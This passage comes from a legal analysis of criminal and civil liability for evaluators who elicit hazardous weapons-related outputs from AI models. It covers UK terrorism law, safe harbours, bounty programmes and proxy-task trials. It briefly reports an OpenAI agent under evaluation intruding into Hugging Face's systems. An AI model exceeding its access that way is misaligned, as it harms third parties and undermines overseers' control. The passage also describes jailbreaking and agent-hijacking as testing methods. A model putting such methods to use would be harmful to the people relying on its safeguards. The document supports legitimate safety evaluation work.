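
1. The defendant had control of a record containing information likely to give practical assistance to a terrorist.
2. He knew that he had the record.
3. He knew what kind of information it contained.

The prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose under section 58. The Lords reached this conclusion by comparing section 58 with section 57. Section 57 covers possessing an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose, and a defendant has a defence if he shows that he had no such purpose. Section 58 concerns the nature of the information, and its definition of the offence does not mention purpose. The American biological weapons offence, by contrast, makes the lack of a peaceful purpose part of the crime.

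A defendant's purpose matters only as part of the excuse. In *R v K* the Court of Appeal had said that any purpose other than helping terrorism was a reasonable excuse, even if it broke some other law. The Lords rejected this because it would acquit a burglar who held the plans of the Home Secretary's security system to steal her jewellery. According to Mental Health Law Online's *R v G; R v J [2009] UKHL 13*, they held that an excuse must be objectively reasonable. G's wish to annoy the officers was not a reasonable excuse, and his illness could not make it one.

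The judge must let the jury decide on an excuse unless no reasonable jury could accept it. The Lords suggested that jurors might consider the defendant's age, background, associates and way of life, how he came to have the information, and how long he kept it.

J's own case shows how this uncertainty can affect a defendant. He first pleaded not guilty, then guilty after the judge indicated a maximum sentence. He withdrew that plea when *R v K* seemed to give him a defence, and pleaded guilty again after the Lords removed it. He told the European Court that nobody could know in advance what a jury would think reasonable. The court unanimously rejected his complaint. It distinguished between not knowing what may be a reasonable excuse, which would make the law too vague, and not knowing whether a jury will accept a particular one. It added that section 58 is not a blanket ban, since it punishes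 only people who lack such an excuse. An evaluator is in the second position, because she can predict what question a jury would have to answer but can't be sure how it would answer.

### Research as an excuse

The Court of Appeal's decision in *R v AY* (2010) is more encouraging for researchers. AY had explosives handbooks and videos on making bombs and a suicide vest. He said he had downloaded them in Sweden, where they were legal to have, to help Somali fighters defend themselves against an invading force. He said he had since given up the idea. Prosecutors asked the court to rule that his purpose could not be part of a reasonable excuse. The court refused because a person can hardly explain why he has a document without saying what he has it for.

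The judges gave two examples that are useful to evaluators. One was a genuine research student, sponsored by the policy institute Chatham House, who needs the documents for a thesis on insurgency. The other was a bomb disposal expert who studies homemade devices so that he can teach people to neutralise them. The expert's work is quite similar to that of an evaluator who elicits a dangerous answer so that the developer can block it.

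The court also refused to limit the defence to officially authorised uses, saying this would mean rewriting the statute. Authority would be highly relevant if a soldier or police officer were on trial, but someone without it can still have a reasonable excuse.

Other parts of the judgment are less favourable to researchers. The court accepted that an excuse is harder to make out if the information is more dangerous, and evaluators look for the most dangerous answers a model will give. Prosecutors can also defeat an excuse they believe to be true by persuading the jury that it does not justify having material of that kind. The excuse must also cover the date in the charge. AY might have had a good reason to download the files but not to keep them. An evaluator who leaves transcripts on a laptop for two years after finishing her report would face the same question about why she kept them.

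### The 2019 amendment and the burden of proof

Parliament added a non-exhaustive list of examples to the defence in 2019. A person has a reasonable excuse if she did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the record contained or was likely to contain such information, or if she acted for the purposes of "carrying out work as a journalist" or "academic research".

The first example rarely helps a researcher who tries to elicit hazardous outputs, since she has good reason to expect them. It could help an evaluator who asked a harmless question and received a hazardous answer, but only until she read it.

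The reference to academic research is more useful, though its strength is open to argument. In the House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Bill Debate* (2018), the minister, Earl Howe, said that the list gave nobody an absolute exemption and that juries would keep their discretion to decide whether an excuse was reasonable. But under the statute Parliament passed, the cases in which a person "has a reasonable excuse" include those in which she acted for academic research. On an ordinary reading, once the jury accepts that this was her purpose, the excuse is established and the jury has no discretion to reject it as unreasonable. A court should start from the text, so the defendant has the better argument, but it would be unwise to plan a test on the assumption that this argument would succeed.

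The wording of section 58 requires the defendant to "prove" her excuse, but under section 118 of the same Act she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. The Home Office circular describes the threshold for raising the issue as low.

The Lords gave the example of a man whom the police stop with a terrorist manual on a disk, and who gives evidence that he found it on a train and was taking it to a police station. If this would be a reasonable excuse, the jury must acquit him unless the prosecution proves that it is untrue. An evaluator could raise her excuse with a dated research plan, a grading sheet and an email to the developer. This division of the burden of proof resembles the one in *Ruan*, the American case on doctors' prescriptions, except that under section 58 an honest but unreasonable belief is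 not enough.

The defence also comes late, because the researcher raises it in court, after any arrest, search and charge. However, the circular says that a likely excuse should affect earlier decisions about whether to investigate or prosecute. The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service in England and Wales, must also consent before any prosecution can begin. The House of Lords treated that requirement as a sign that Parliament did not want every breach prosecuted.

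### Who counts as an academic researcher?

The statute does not define academic research. A member of the House of Lords asked Howe whether "academic" meant only professional academics, and Howe replied that it would depend on the facts. Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament, shows that an earlier amendment would have listed "research" without the word "academic", along with the duties of elected officials and public servants. Parliament enacted the narrower wording. A prosecutor could therefore argue that "academic" must exclude some research. A defendant could reply that "academic" describes the research, not the researcher's employer, whereas the journalism example refers to work "as a journalist".

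A company employee who tests her employer's model before release would have some difficulty calling her work academic, especially if the results stay inside the company. Her claim is stronger if the team uses a systematic method and publishes a paper. She may not need to make that claim, because she can rely on the general defence. Her employer wants to find the dangerous answers to block them, and the EU AI Act may oblige it to look. A jury would probably accept that explanation, provided she kept to the test and did not take files home.

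The position of an evaluator at a non-profit is less clear, though the wording perhaps favours her more. Her group exists to produce research and usually publishes its findings. Chatham House is not a university either, though the student in the Court of Appeal's example was writing a thesis. The evaluator's case would be stronger if someone outside the group had reviewed the plan, because a prosecutor could otherwise say that six people had decided for themselves that their work was research.

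An unaffiliated researcher can use the same defence but has the least evidence to support it, because nobody assigned her the work or can confirm why she did it. McIntyre notes that the amended law still criminalises viewing out of simple curiosity, and someone who tries a few alarming prompts one evening and writes up the results afterwards may struggle to show that she began with any other motive. Under the factors the Lords listed, her background and associates would also matter, so two people who ran an identical test might receive different verdicts. Hall reported seeing no evidence of biased or heavy-handed use of terrorism law in 2023, which is some reassurance about prosecutors but does not bind a jury. An unaffiliated researcher could strengthen her defence considerably by writing down her question and method before she starts.

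### Disclosing nuclear information

Two British offences concern disclosing nuclear information. One of them, in section 79 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, makes it a crime to disclose anything that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends to prejudice that security or is reckless about it. According to the Act's official notes, the offence covers licensed sites, material held on them, and material travelling to or from them or aboard a British ship. A person can commit the offence outside the UK.

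A model's answer about how to get past the guards at a named power station might threaten the security of that site, whereas an account of how a bomb works normally would not. Holding the answer about the guards is not an offence under section 79, but passing it on could be. An evaluator can argue that sending it securely to the developer or the regulator was a reasonable risk, but cannot argue this about posting it online.

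Section 80 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* lets the government make regulations prohibiting disclosures about uranium enrichment. The regulations may create defences, extend to acts abroad, and allow the Secretary of State or the Office for Nuclear Regulation to authorise a disclosure. An evaluator with a detailed answer about enrichment therefore has to check the regulations as well as the Act, and can ask an official body for permission to disclose it.

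### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, has the strongest excuse of any British evaluator because evaluating dangerous capabilities is its official job. But section 58 of the Terrorism Act does not expressly exempt the Institute or anyone else acting on behalf of the Crown. Section 58B, which bans travel to designated areas abroad, does have a Crown exemption, and the Home Office circular says it covers government contractors.

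British courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown unless Parliament says so or clearly implies it. It is uncertain how far that presumption would protect an individual official, and a prosecutor could cite section 58B as evidence that Parliament writes an explicit exemption when it wants one. The question is unlikely to reach a court, because the Director of Public Prosecutions would have to consent to prosecuting civil servants for doing their jobs. The question matters more for the institute's outside contractors. Their contract is good evidence of a reasonable excuse for the work it describes, but not for a side project, even on the same laptop. Parliament has passed a specific defence for AI testing involving child-abuse imagery, but has not added a testing defence to section 58.

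### Australia and Germany

Other countries also punish people for having or sharing dangerous information, but Australia and Germany give much more weight to what the person intended.

| Law | What it covers | Mental element | Research exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Collecting, recording, possessing or viewing online information useful to a terrorist | For possession, knowledge of having the record and of the kind of information in it | Academic research is a reasonable excuse |
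| Australia, Criminal Code, section 101.5 | Collecting or making a document connected with preparing, carrying out or assisting a terrorist act | Knowledge of the connection, or recklessness about it | None by name, but there is no offence if the person did not intend to facilitate terrorism |
| Germany, Criminal Code, section 91 | Obtaining instructions for serious political violence, or sharing them in circumstances likely to encourage it | For obtaining, a purpose of committing such violence | Research and teaching are exempt from the sharing offence |
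| Germany, War Weapons Control Act, section 20 | Developing, making or dealing in biological or chemical weapons, or promoting such acts | Intention, with lower penalties for carelessness | Protective work is exempt, and the weapons list excludes items that serve civil purposes or scientific research |

The Australian offence resembles section 58 in that knowledge of the document's connection with terrorism is enough to establish it, but it has an exception for people who did not intend to facilitate terrorism. An honest evaluator can rely on this exception without persuading a jury that her project was reasonable, though she must point to evidence that she lacked that intention. In *The Queen v Khazaal* (2012), the High Court of Australia restored the conviction of a man who had compiled an online book on jihad, because the evidence at his trial did not raise a reasonable possibility that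 he lacked the intention to facilitate terrorism.

In Germany, an evaluator who collects a model's answers does not commit the section 91 offence of obtaining instructions, because she does not plan an attack. Section 89a covers preparing serious political violence, including by receiving weapons training, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2014 that the person must be firmly resolved to commit the violence. Germany's weapons-control law could be harsher because it covers careless conduct. But it concerns weapons, and it is unclear, as under American law, whether a design in a transcript can count as developing one. The United Kingdom and Germany amend their terrorism laws fairly often, so anyone planning a test in either country would need to check the current text.

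### The non-profit's British employee in London

Suppose the non-profit's British employee moves to London, logs in to the group's servers from her flat and copies the 40 hazardous transcripts to her laptop. She has viewed the files over the internet, made records of them and now possesses them. If a transcript would give a terrorist practical help, the prosecution could easily prove the other elements of the offence, since she knows she has the file and her group has labeled it hazardous. The label would not prove that the contents are useful, because the graders may have been too cautious. Some of the other 360 transcripts might also be covered by the offence, if she has copies and knows what is in them.

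She would then rely on her excuse. The group's fixed question set, its grading, its report to the developer and its published summary are good evidence of research, and a jury could well accept the work as academic. The developer's contract supports her account of the closed model. She has no such contract for the open-weight model, but section 58 does not require permission, so the lack of one does not defeat her excuse.

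The copies are the weakest part of her case. The group gave all 40 files to everyone in the office, whether or not they needed them, and a prosecutor would ask why she still has the full text at home now that the summary is published. She could answer that the group might want to re-grade the files, but that reason would be stronger if the group had written it down beforehand and kept the files in a restricted store. Deleting her own copies would end her possession but would not undo any offence she had already committed.

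According to the Home Office circular, section 58 applies to UK nationals and residents even when they act abroad, so she was already subject to it in the United States before moving to London. It does not apply to her four American colleagues or her South African colleague unless they live or act in the UK. If one of them brings the 40 transcripts to a London conference on a laptop, he possesses them in the UK and would need his own reasonable excuse.

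## What company promises and government policies protect today

Under most safe harbours, a developer promises not to sue evaluators for testing its systems. The U.S. Justice Department also tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers with computer crimes. Neither protection covers the weapons, secrecy and export laws, and no American authority is publicly known to have promised researchers general protection from them.

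### Seven developers in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) started much of this debate by comparing the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Every company's terms except Cohere's prohibited common safety tests such as jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards. Cohere allowed these tests if researchers immediately reported any forbidden output and used it only to document the result.

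OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised not to sue some researchers, but the promises covered research on ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta also kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety, though the researchers still found its scope ambiguous.

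The paper's evidence of harm is more about account suspensions than lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Most of those cases are anonymous, and they acknowledge that their sample leaves out people already deterred by legal uncertainty. They cite no lawsuit against an AI evaluator. Their closest example is OpenAI's argument, in its defense against a copyright suit, that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

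Under a proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. It would treat their access as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, and waive any usage terms that forbid the tests. It would also give up claims under section 1201 of the copyright code, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. If somebody else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days.

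A promise not to sue doesn't prevent an account ban, so the paper also proposed a technical safe harbour. A researcher would register her affiliation, topic and timetable in advance. If the company's monitoring flagged her account, staff would compare her queries with the registration, and ideally an independent reviewer would hear any appeal. This would suit the invented non-profit, which had a fixed set of 200 questions, but it would suit an unaffiliated researcher less well because the company would also check whether a recognised institution backed the account.

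Longpre and colleagues said that company promises protect researchers from civil but not criminal liability. They warned that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal in some places, even for testing. They were referring mainly to images and video, but the warning applies equally to weapons information.

### What the companies have changed

In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was about to test one with HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, known as bug bounties. The following February, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that comprehensively protected outside evaluators.

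Anthropic now pays selected outsiders to elicit hazardous output. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model for testing. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, and can earn up to $35,000 for each new one. This is probably the clearest permission any developer has published for weapons-related elicitation.

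Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not publish a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or reveal information about the models they tested. Anthropic does not mention lawsuits in its public description of the programme, so a participant would have to check the agreement for any protection against them. The non-profit could not have run its study through this programme, because it wrote its own questions, covered chemical and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, and wanted to publish.

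People who test Claude without an invitation get much less protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The rules for Anthropic's public bug bounty, dated 7 May 2026, also exclude jailbreaks and harmful content. Anthropic invites people to email it about such problems, but that invitation includes no promise about how the company will treat people who looked for them.

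Both Anthropic policies leave it to the company's "sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith, as they did in 2024. Both also require the researcher to comply with all applicable laws, so an evaluator who accidentally broke an export rule might lose the company's protection as well. The public bounty rules forbid researchers to keep any data they collect, which makes sense for a security tester who accidentally finds customer records but would be unworkable for an evaluator who has to grade transcripts.

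In July 2024 OpenAI also promised safe harbour for research on "model issues" that followed its bug bounty policy. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, but excluded jailbreaks (OpenAI 2026). Researchers can apply to join its occasional private campaigns on biological risks. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws, case by case, if the flaws lead directly to harm and it can fix them. Its separate policy on technical security vulnerabilities also excludes jailbreaks and directs people to other channels. An evaluator who wants to rely on the 2024 promise should get written confirmation that it still applies to her test.

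OpenAI also commissions tests from a network of outside experts whom it vets and selects. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

Researcher-access schemes can offer less protection than they appear to. Anthropic's scheme gives safety researchers free credit, typically $1,000, to pay for queries. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic's standard usage policies still apply, so the credit does not permit queries that those policies forbid.

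*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The "Safe harbor" indicator covers whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith outside evaluators. A company could apparently earn that point even if its policy is unhelpful to them.

### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. It is a standard set of promises that the company's customers can adopt, and it extends a 2022 framework for ordinary security research. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorised work.

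The AI framework expressly covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also fixes some weaknesses in the promises that companies had written for themselves. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, explains that an organisation should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. The organisation and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. An organisation also cannot withdraw protection retroactively. Anthropic's rules are narrower, preserving the old terms only for flaws that a researcher disclosed before the rules changed, so a study in progress might not qualify.

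HackerOne's framework binds only organisations that adopt it, and only for AI systems they own or control. Adopting it doesn't change a programme's existing scope, so an evaluator has to check that the scope includes the model she wants to test. HackerOne does not explain what "supporting" a researcher involves, and its announcement doesn't commit an adopting organisation to paying her lawyer or mention account suspensions.

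It is unclear how many leading developers have adopted the AI framework. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, and Anthropic (2026) displayed the older security safe harbour on a disclosure programme that it had closed to new reports by May. The AI framework field is blank in the record for Anthropic's current public bounty, which is weak evidence that Anthropic has not adopted the framework.

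### What a developer can waive

A developer can waive its right to sue for breach of its terms, but the state decides whether to prosecute a crime. The developer can promise not to report a researcher to the police, as GitHub does for good-faith violations of its bug bounty rules, but it can't stop a prosecutor who learns of the test another way. Anthropic's safe harbour is subject to the company's legal obligations, so Anthropic would presumably still hand over records under a court order.

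A developer's permission matters in criminal law when the offence depends on a lack of permission. The CFAA punishes access to a computer without authorisation, which the owner can normally give, so a developer's written consent to a test on its servers removes most of the basis for a hacking charge over that test. The weapons statutes, the Atomic Energy Act and the export rules give developers no such power. A written contract may help an evaluator show that her purpose was research, but it is not a licence under those laws.

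A developer's permission to test its model does not override the rights of third parties, such as a company whose servers it rents or whose software it connects to the model. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes systems that third parties own or operate, and OpenAI requires anyone who tests its agents' connections to outside tools to follow those third parties' terms. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's permission for its own test could not bind Hugging Face.

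To reduce this risk, GitHub obtains an affected company's commitment not to sue before giving it details of a report, and reveals the researcher's identity only with her written permission. An evaluator could ask for similar terms, but they would not help if the affected company discovered the intrusion on its own.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that developers need not wait for legislation, because they can approximate a safe harbour by publishing testing permissions, reporting channels and promises not to retaliate. This argument holds for disputes between developers and evaluators.

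Testing the non-profit's open-weight model involves no account that anyone could suspend. Longpre and colleagues gave this as a reason why Meta's Llama models were popular among testers. The model's licence may still contain conditions. For example, Llama 2's licence ended if a user brought its outputs into intellectual property litigation. The group should therefore read the licence, even though it has no developer to negotiate with.

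### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Justice Department announced in 2022 that federal prosecutors should decline to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety.

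An evaluator's work may not fit this definition, because a chatbot that explains how to make a toxin is unsafe but does not necessarily have a "security flaw". Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and turned to an industry framework when it received none.

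This gap may matter less for a researcher who only asks questions through her own account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him. The police officer in that case had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to search the database he misused. By the same reasoning, a researcher who asks a forbidden question of a chatbot she may lawfully use probably breaks the company's terms but does not commit a federal hacking offence. The argument is weaker if she used a false identity to regain access after a ban.

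The policy instructs federal prosecutors. It does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws, or companies that sue under the CFAA. The department also states that the policy creates no enforceable right, so a defendant could not have her case dismissed just because a prosecutor ignored it.

She would struggle to use the policy as an official assurance, the defence that worked for the witnesses in *Raley*. The department has said which cases it should decline, not that the conduct is legal, and it expressly warned people not to rely on the policy. More importantly, the policy covers only the CFAA, so a prosecutor could follow it and still bring a charge over Restricted Data or an unlicensed export.

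### Copyright exemptions

Section 1201 forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, decides which activities to exempt. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* points out that this exemption expressly gives no defence under other laws, including the CFAA.

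In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024, after the Register of Copyrights concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms and that an exemption would not remove them.

This refusal to grant a copyright exemption probably did little harm to evaluators. A researcher who persuades a chatbot to answer a question may not have unlocked a copyrighted work at all, and an exemption would not have stopped a company from suspending her account or protected her from a weapons charge. It would have been more useful to a researcher who had to break encryption to examine a model's software.

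A new rulemaking opened in 2026, with petitions due by 24 August and comments on renewing existing exemptions due by 28 September. The current exemptions run until October 2027, so an evaluator planning a test now would work from the 2024 rule.

### NIST's draft advice

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, has recommended a safe harbour for AI safety research. The second draft of *AI 800-1*, from January 2025, advises developers to publish a policy on reporting flaws and to protect outside safety researchers who act in good faith. It also recommends "support and accommodations for vetted external researchers".

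NIST had not issued a final version of the guidance by late August 2026, and because it is voluntary, a developer can ignore it without penalty. If a developer does follow it, an evaluator gets only the protection that the developer then promises. For now, the guidance is mainly useful in negotiation, where an evaluator can show a reluctant company that a federal agency considers a safe harbour good practice.

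Other parts of the draft could make independent testing harder. NIST acknowledges that developers often cannot tell cyber misuse from security research without more context, yet its suggested safeguards include request filters and monitoring of user accounts. It also suggests giving "verified organizations and developers" access to some cyber capabilities before other users. A six-person group might struggle to get verified, and an individual would find it even harder.

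### State and federal bills

Disclose.io, which campaigns for protection for security researchers, reviewed ten measures from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026). Four are already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io found that none of the ten makes researchers liable for anything, and that none contains a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses an advanced model.

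Several of the measures mention "good faith", but only for developers' statements or for employees who report wrongdoing. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges doing academic AI research from developers' duties, but this does not protect an outside group that tests someone else's model. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so an authorised test does not count as one, but this exclusion is also narrower than a safe harbour.

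In its review, Disclose.io argues that these laws could still affect researchers indirectly, because a developer that must plan for cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, even when the user has permission to test the system. Disclose.io labels this an inference. The measures that name cyberattacks define catastrophic risk by more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and ordinary security research falls far below these thresholds. Disclose.io responds that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory reach them, because they can't easily separate good uses from bad ones.

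The same reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to the help with weapons that the Illinois act lists as a catastrophic risk, because evaluators deliberately make their requests for it hard to distinguish from a criminal's. But developers were refusing these requests well before the act, so it is hard to say how much any new refusal would be due to the law.

Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside assessment of AI. In versions debated in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models, and at one stage it offered certified developers a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither of those versions protected an evaluator from liability for eliciting hazardous output. A tester could rely on California's September 2026 law on AI auditors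 for that protection only if the final text limits the tester's own liability.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. It might therefore remove some of the state rules, and disclose.io found no protection for security research in it. The federal bills of autumn 2026 need the same check as California's law. An evaluator cannot rely on any of these bills until Congress passes it.

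### Working under a government contract

A government contract can protect an evaluator better than a company's promise because some statutes make exceptions for official work. Section 1201 exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective, information security or intelligence activity by government staff or people working under a government contract. It defines "information security" as finding and fixing weaknesses in government computers, so a contractor testing a commercial chatbot would have to rely on one of the other three categories. The CFAA's exception covers law enforcement and intelligence agencies but does not mention contractors.

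The authority also has to come from the right part of government. A contract with the Commerce Department, for example, would not entitle an evaluator to receive Restricted Data, and no agency's contract automatically counts as an export licence.

In a civil case, a contractor can sometimes share the government's immunity from suit. The Supreme Court held in *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940) that a contractor was not liable for carrying out work that the government had validly authorised. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) it refused to protect a contractor that had allegedly broken both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. An evaluator who runs tests beyond those described in her contract may therefore lose this protection for the additional tests.

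The contract would be strong evidence of a research purpose in a criminal case, and prosecutors would be reluctant to charge an evaluator for work another agency had paid her to do. But it does not give her general immunity, because a contracting officer normally cannot waive a criminal statute. Before starting, she should ask the agency to state in writing the legal authority for each sensitive act, who may read the transcripts, and how long she may keep them.

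### Which protection covers which liability

The last column covers the weapons, secrecy and export laws.

| Protection | Lawsuit or account ban by the developer | Claims by third parties | Computer-crime charge | Weapons, secrecy or export liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public bug bounty | No safe harbour for testing what a model will say | None | Little help with testing model content | None |
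| Anthropic's model-safety bounty | Permission for accepted participants, within the programme's limits | None | Permission is evidence of authorised access | None beyond evidence of purpose |
| HackerOne's AI framework, where an organisation has adopted it | No legal action over good-faith research, but no stated promise about account bans | Support, but no immunity | The organisation treats the research as authorised | None beyond evidence of purpose |
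| The non-profit's contract | Covers the closed model, as far as the terms go | None | Permission is evidence of authorised access to the closed model | None beyond evidence of purpose |
| Justice Department charging policy | None | None | Federal prosecutors should decline CFAA charges over good-faith security research | None |
| Copyright exemption for security research | Answers a section 1201 claim only | Answers a section 1201 claim only | None under the CFAA | None |
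| NIST's draft advice | None unless the developer adopts it | None | None | None |
| The ten state measures | None | None | None | None |
| US government contract | Depends on the developer's consent | Sometimes, for work that the government validly authorised | Strong evidence of authority, but no general immunity | Only where the particular law recognises that agency's authority |

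## Planning an evaluation to reduce legal risk

Before an evaluator starts prompting the model, she has to decide what question to ask, whether to use real or proxy tasks, who will do the work and where, which permissions to get, how to record her purpose, what to keep, who may see it, and what to publish. Each decision reduces a different liability, but most also limit what she can learn about the model. This is general analysis, not legal advice, and a lawyer would have to apply it to a particular test.

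### A question narrow enough to answer

A narrow research question can limit how much hazardous information an evaluation collects. Asking whether a model is dangerous could justify collecting almost anything, but an evaluation needs no weapons information at all to test whether the model helps people without laboratory training to grow cells.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives sample wording for a developer. In its example, the developer is concerned about a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 trying to make one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. The developer explains why a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant to that threat. An evaluator who can't write a similar paragraph probably doesn't know yet which outputs she needs.

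The researcher should also decide what result would count as material uplift. In Amazon's study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues treated uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range.

A narrow research question mainly helps where the researcher's purpose is legally relevant, as in the American biological and chemical offences and the British defence of reasonable excuse. But she may miss a danger she didn't think to ask about. She can explore more freely in a separate phase with its own limits.

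### Direct tasks and proxy tasks

An evaluator can ask a model for the dangerous output itself, such as a plan for an attack (a direct task), or for a harmless substitute (a proxy task). Bengio and colleagues give synthesising pharmaceuticals and growing low-risk bacteria as examples of proxy tasks.

In a laboratory evaluation, using a proxy removes most of the risk under the weapons statutes, because the evaluator never holds a banned material. In a text-only evaluation, a proxy mainly reduces the risk under export law and section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act, because an answer about a harmless microbe is less likely to contain a listed production method or give a terrorist practical help. Outside groups have the most reason to prefer a proxy when the subject is nuclear weapon design, because they cannot easily check whether a direct answer is Restricted Data.

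Testing with proxies for hazardous agents leaves uncertainty about what the result means. Developers accept that uncertainty in some of their own tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private tests built around harmful biological agents or "intentional proxies" of them, and lists among its limitations how well the tests represent real-world capabilities.

### What a laboratory proxy can measure

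*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which shows how much an evaluator can learn without making anything dangerous. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and language models (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

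The researchers used only harmless materials: human cells that had tested negative for pathogens, a laboratory strain of bacteria that does not cause disease, and a similarly safe virus. They also kept the five tasks biologically separate, so that completing them all would not produce a dangerous organism. None of the materials appears to meet the US definition of a biological agent, and the research purpose would justify them even if they did.

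The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between.

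The trial did not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the success rate they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some secondary results favoured the models. The group that had them did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis chosen after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models seem to have given a modest benefit, or possibly none.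 Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### The disputed step from proxy to weapon

This trial's implications for weapons are hard to judge because some of its conditions were easier than those of a real attempt and others were harder. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or hide what they were doing, so a novice working alone would probably do worse. But they had only eight weeks and four hours of training in using the models, which are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or concluding that the participants could have completed a whole project independently.

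The choice of task also affects an evaluation's results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the trial with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices using models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. An evaluator who tested only the computer tasks would have been much more alarmed than one who tested only the laboratory work, and neither would have tested every step needed to make a weapon.

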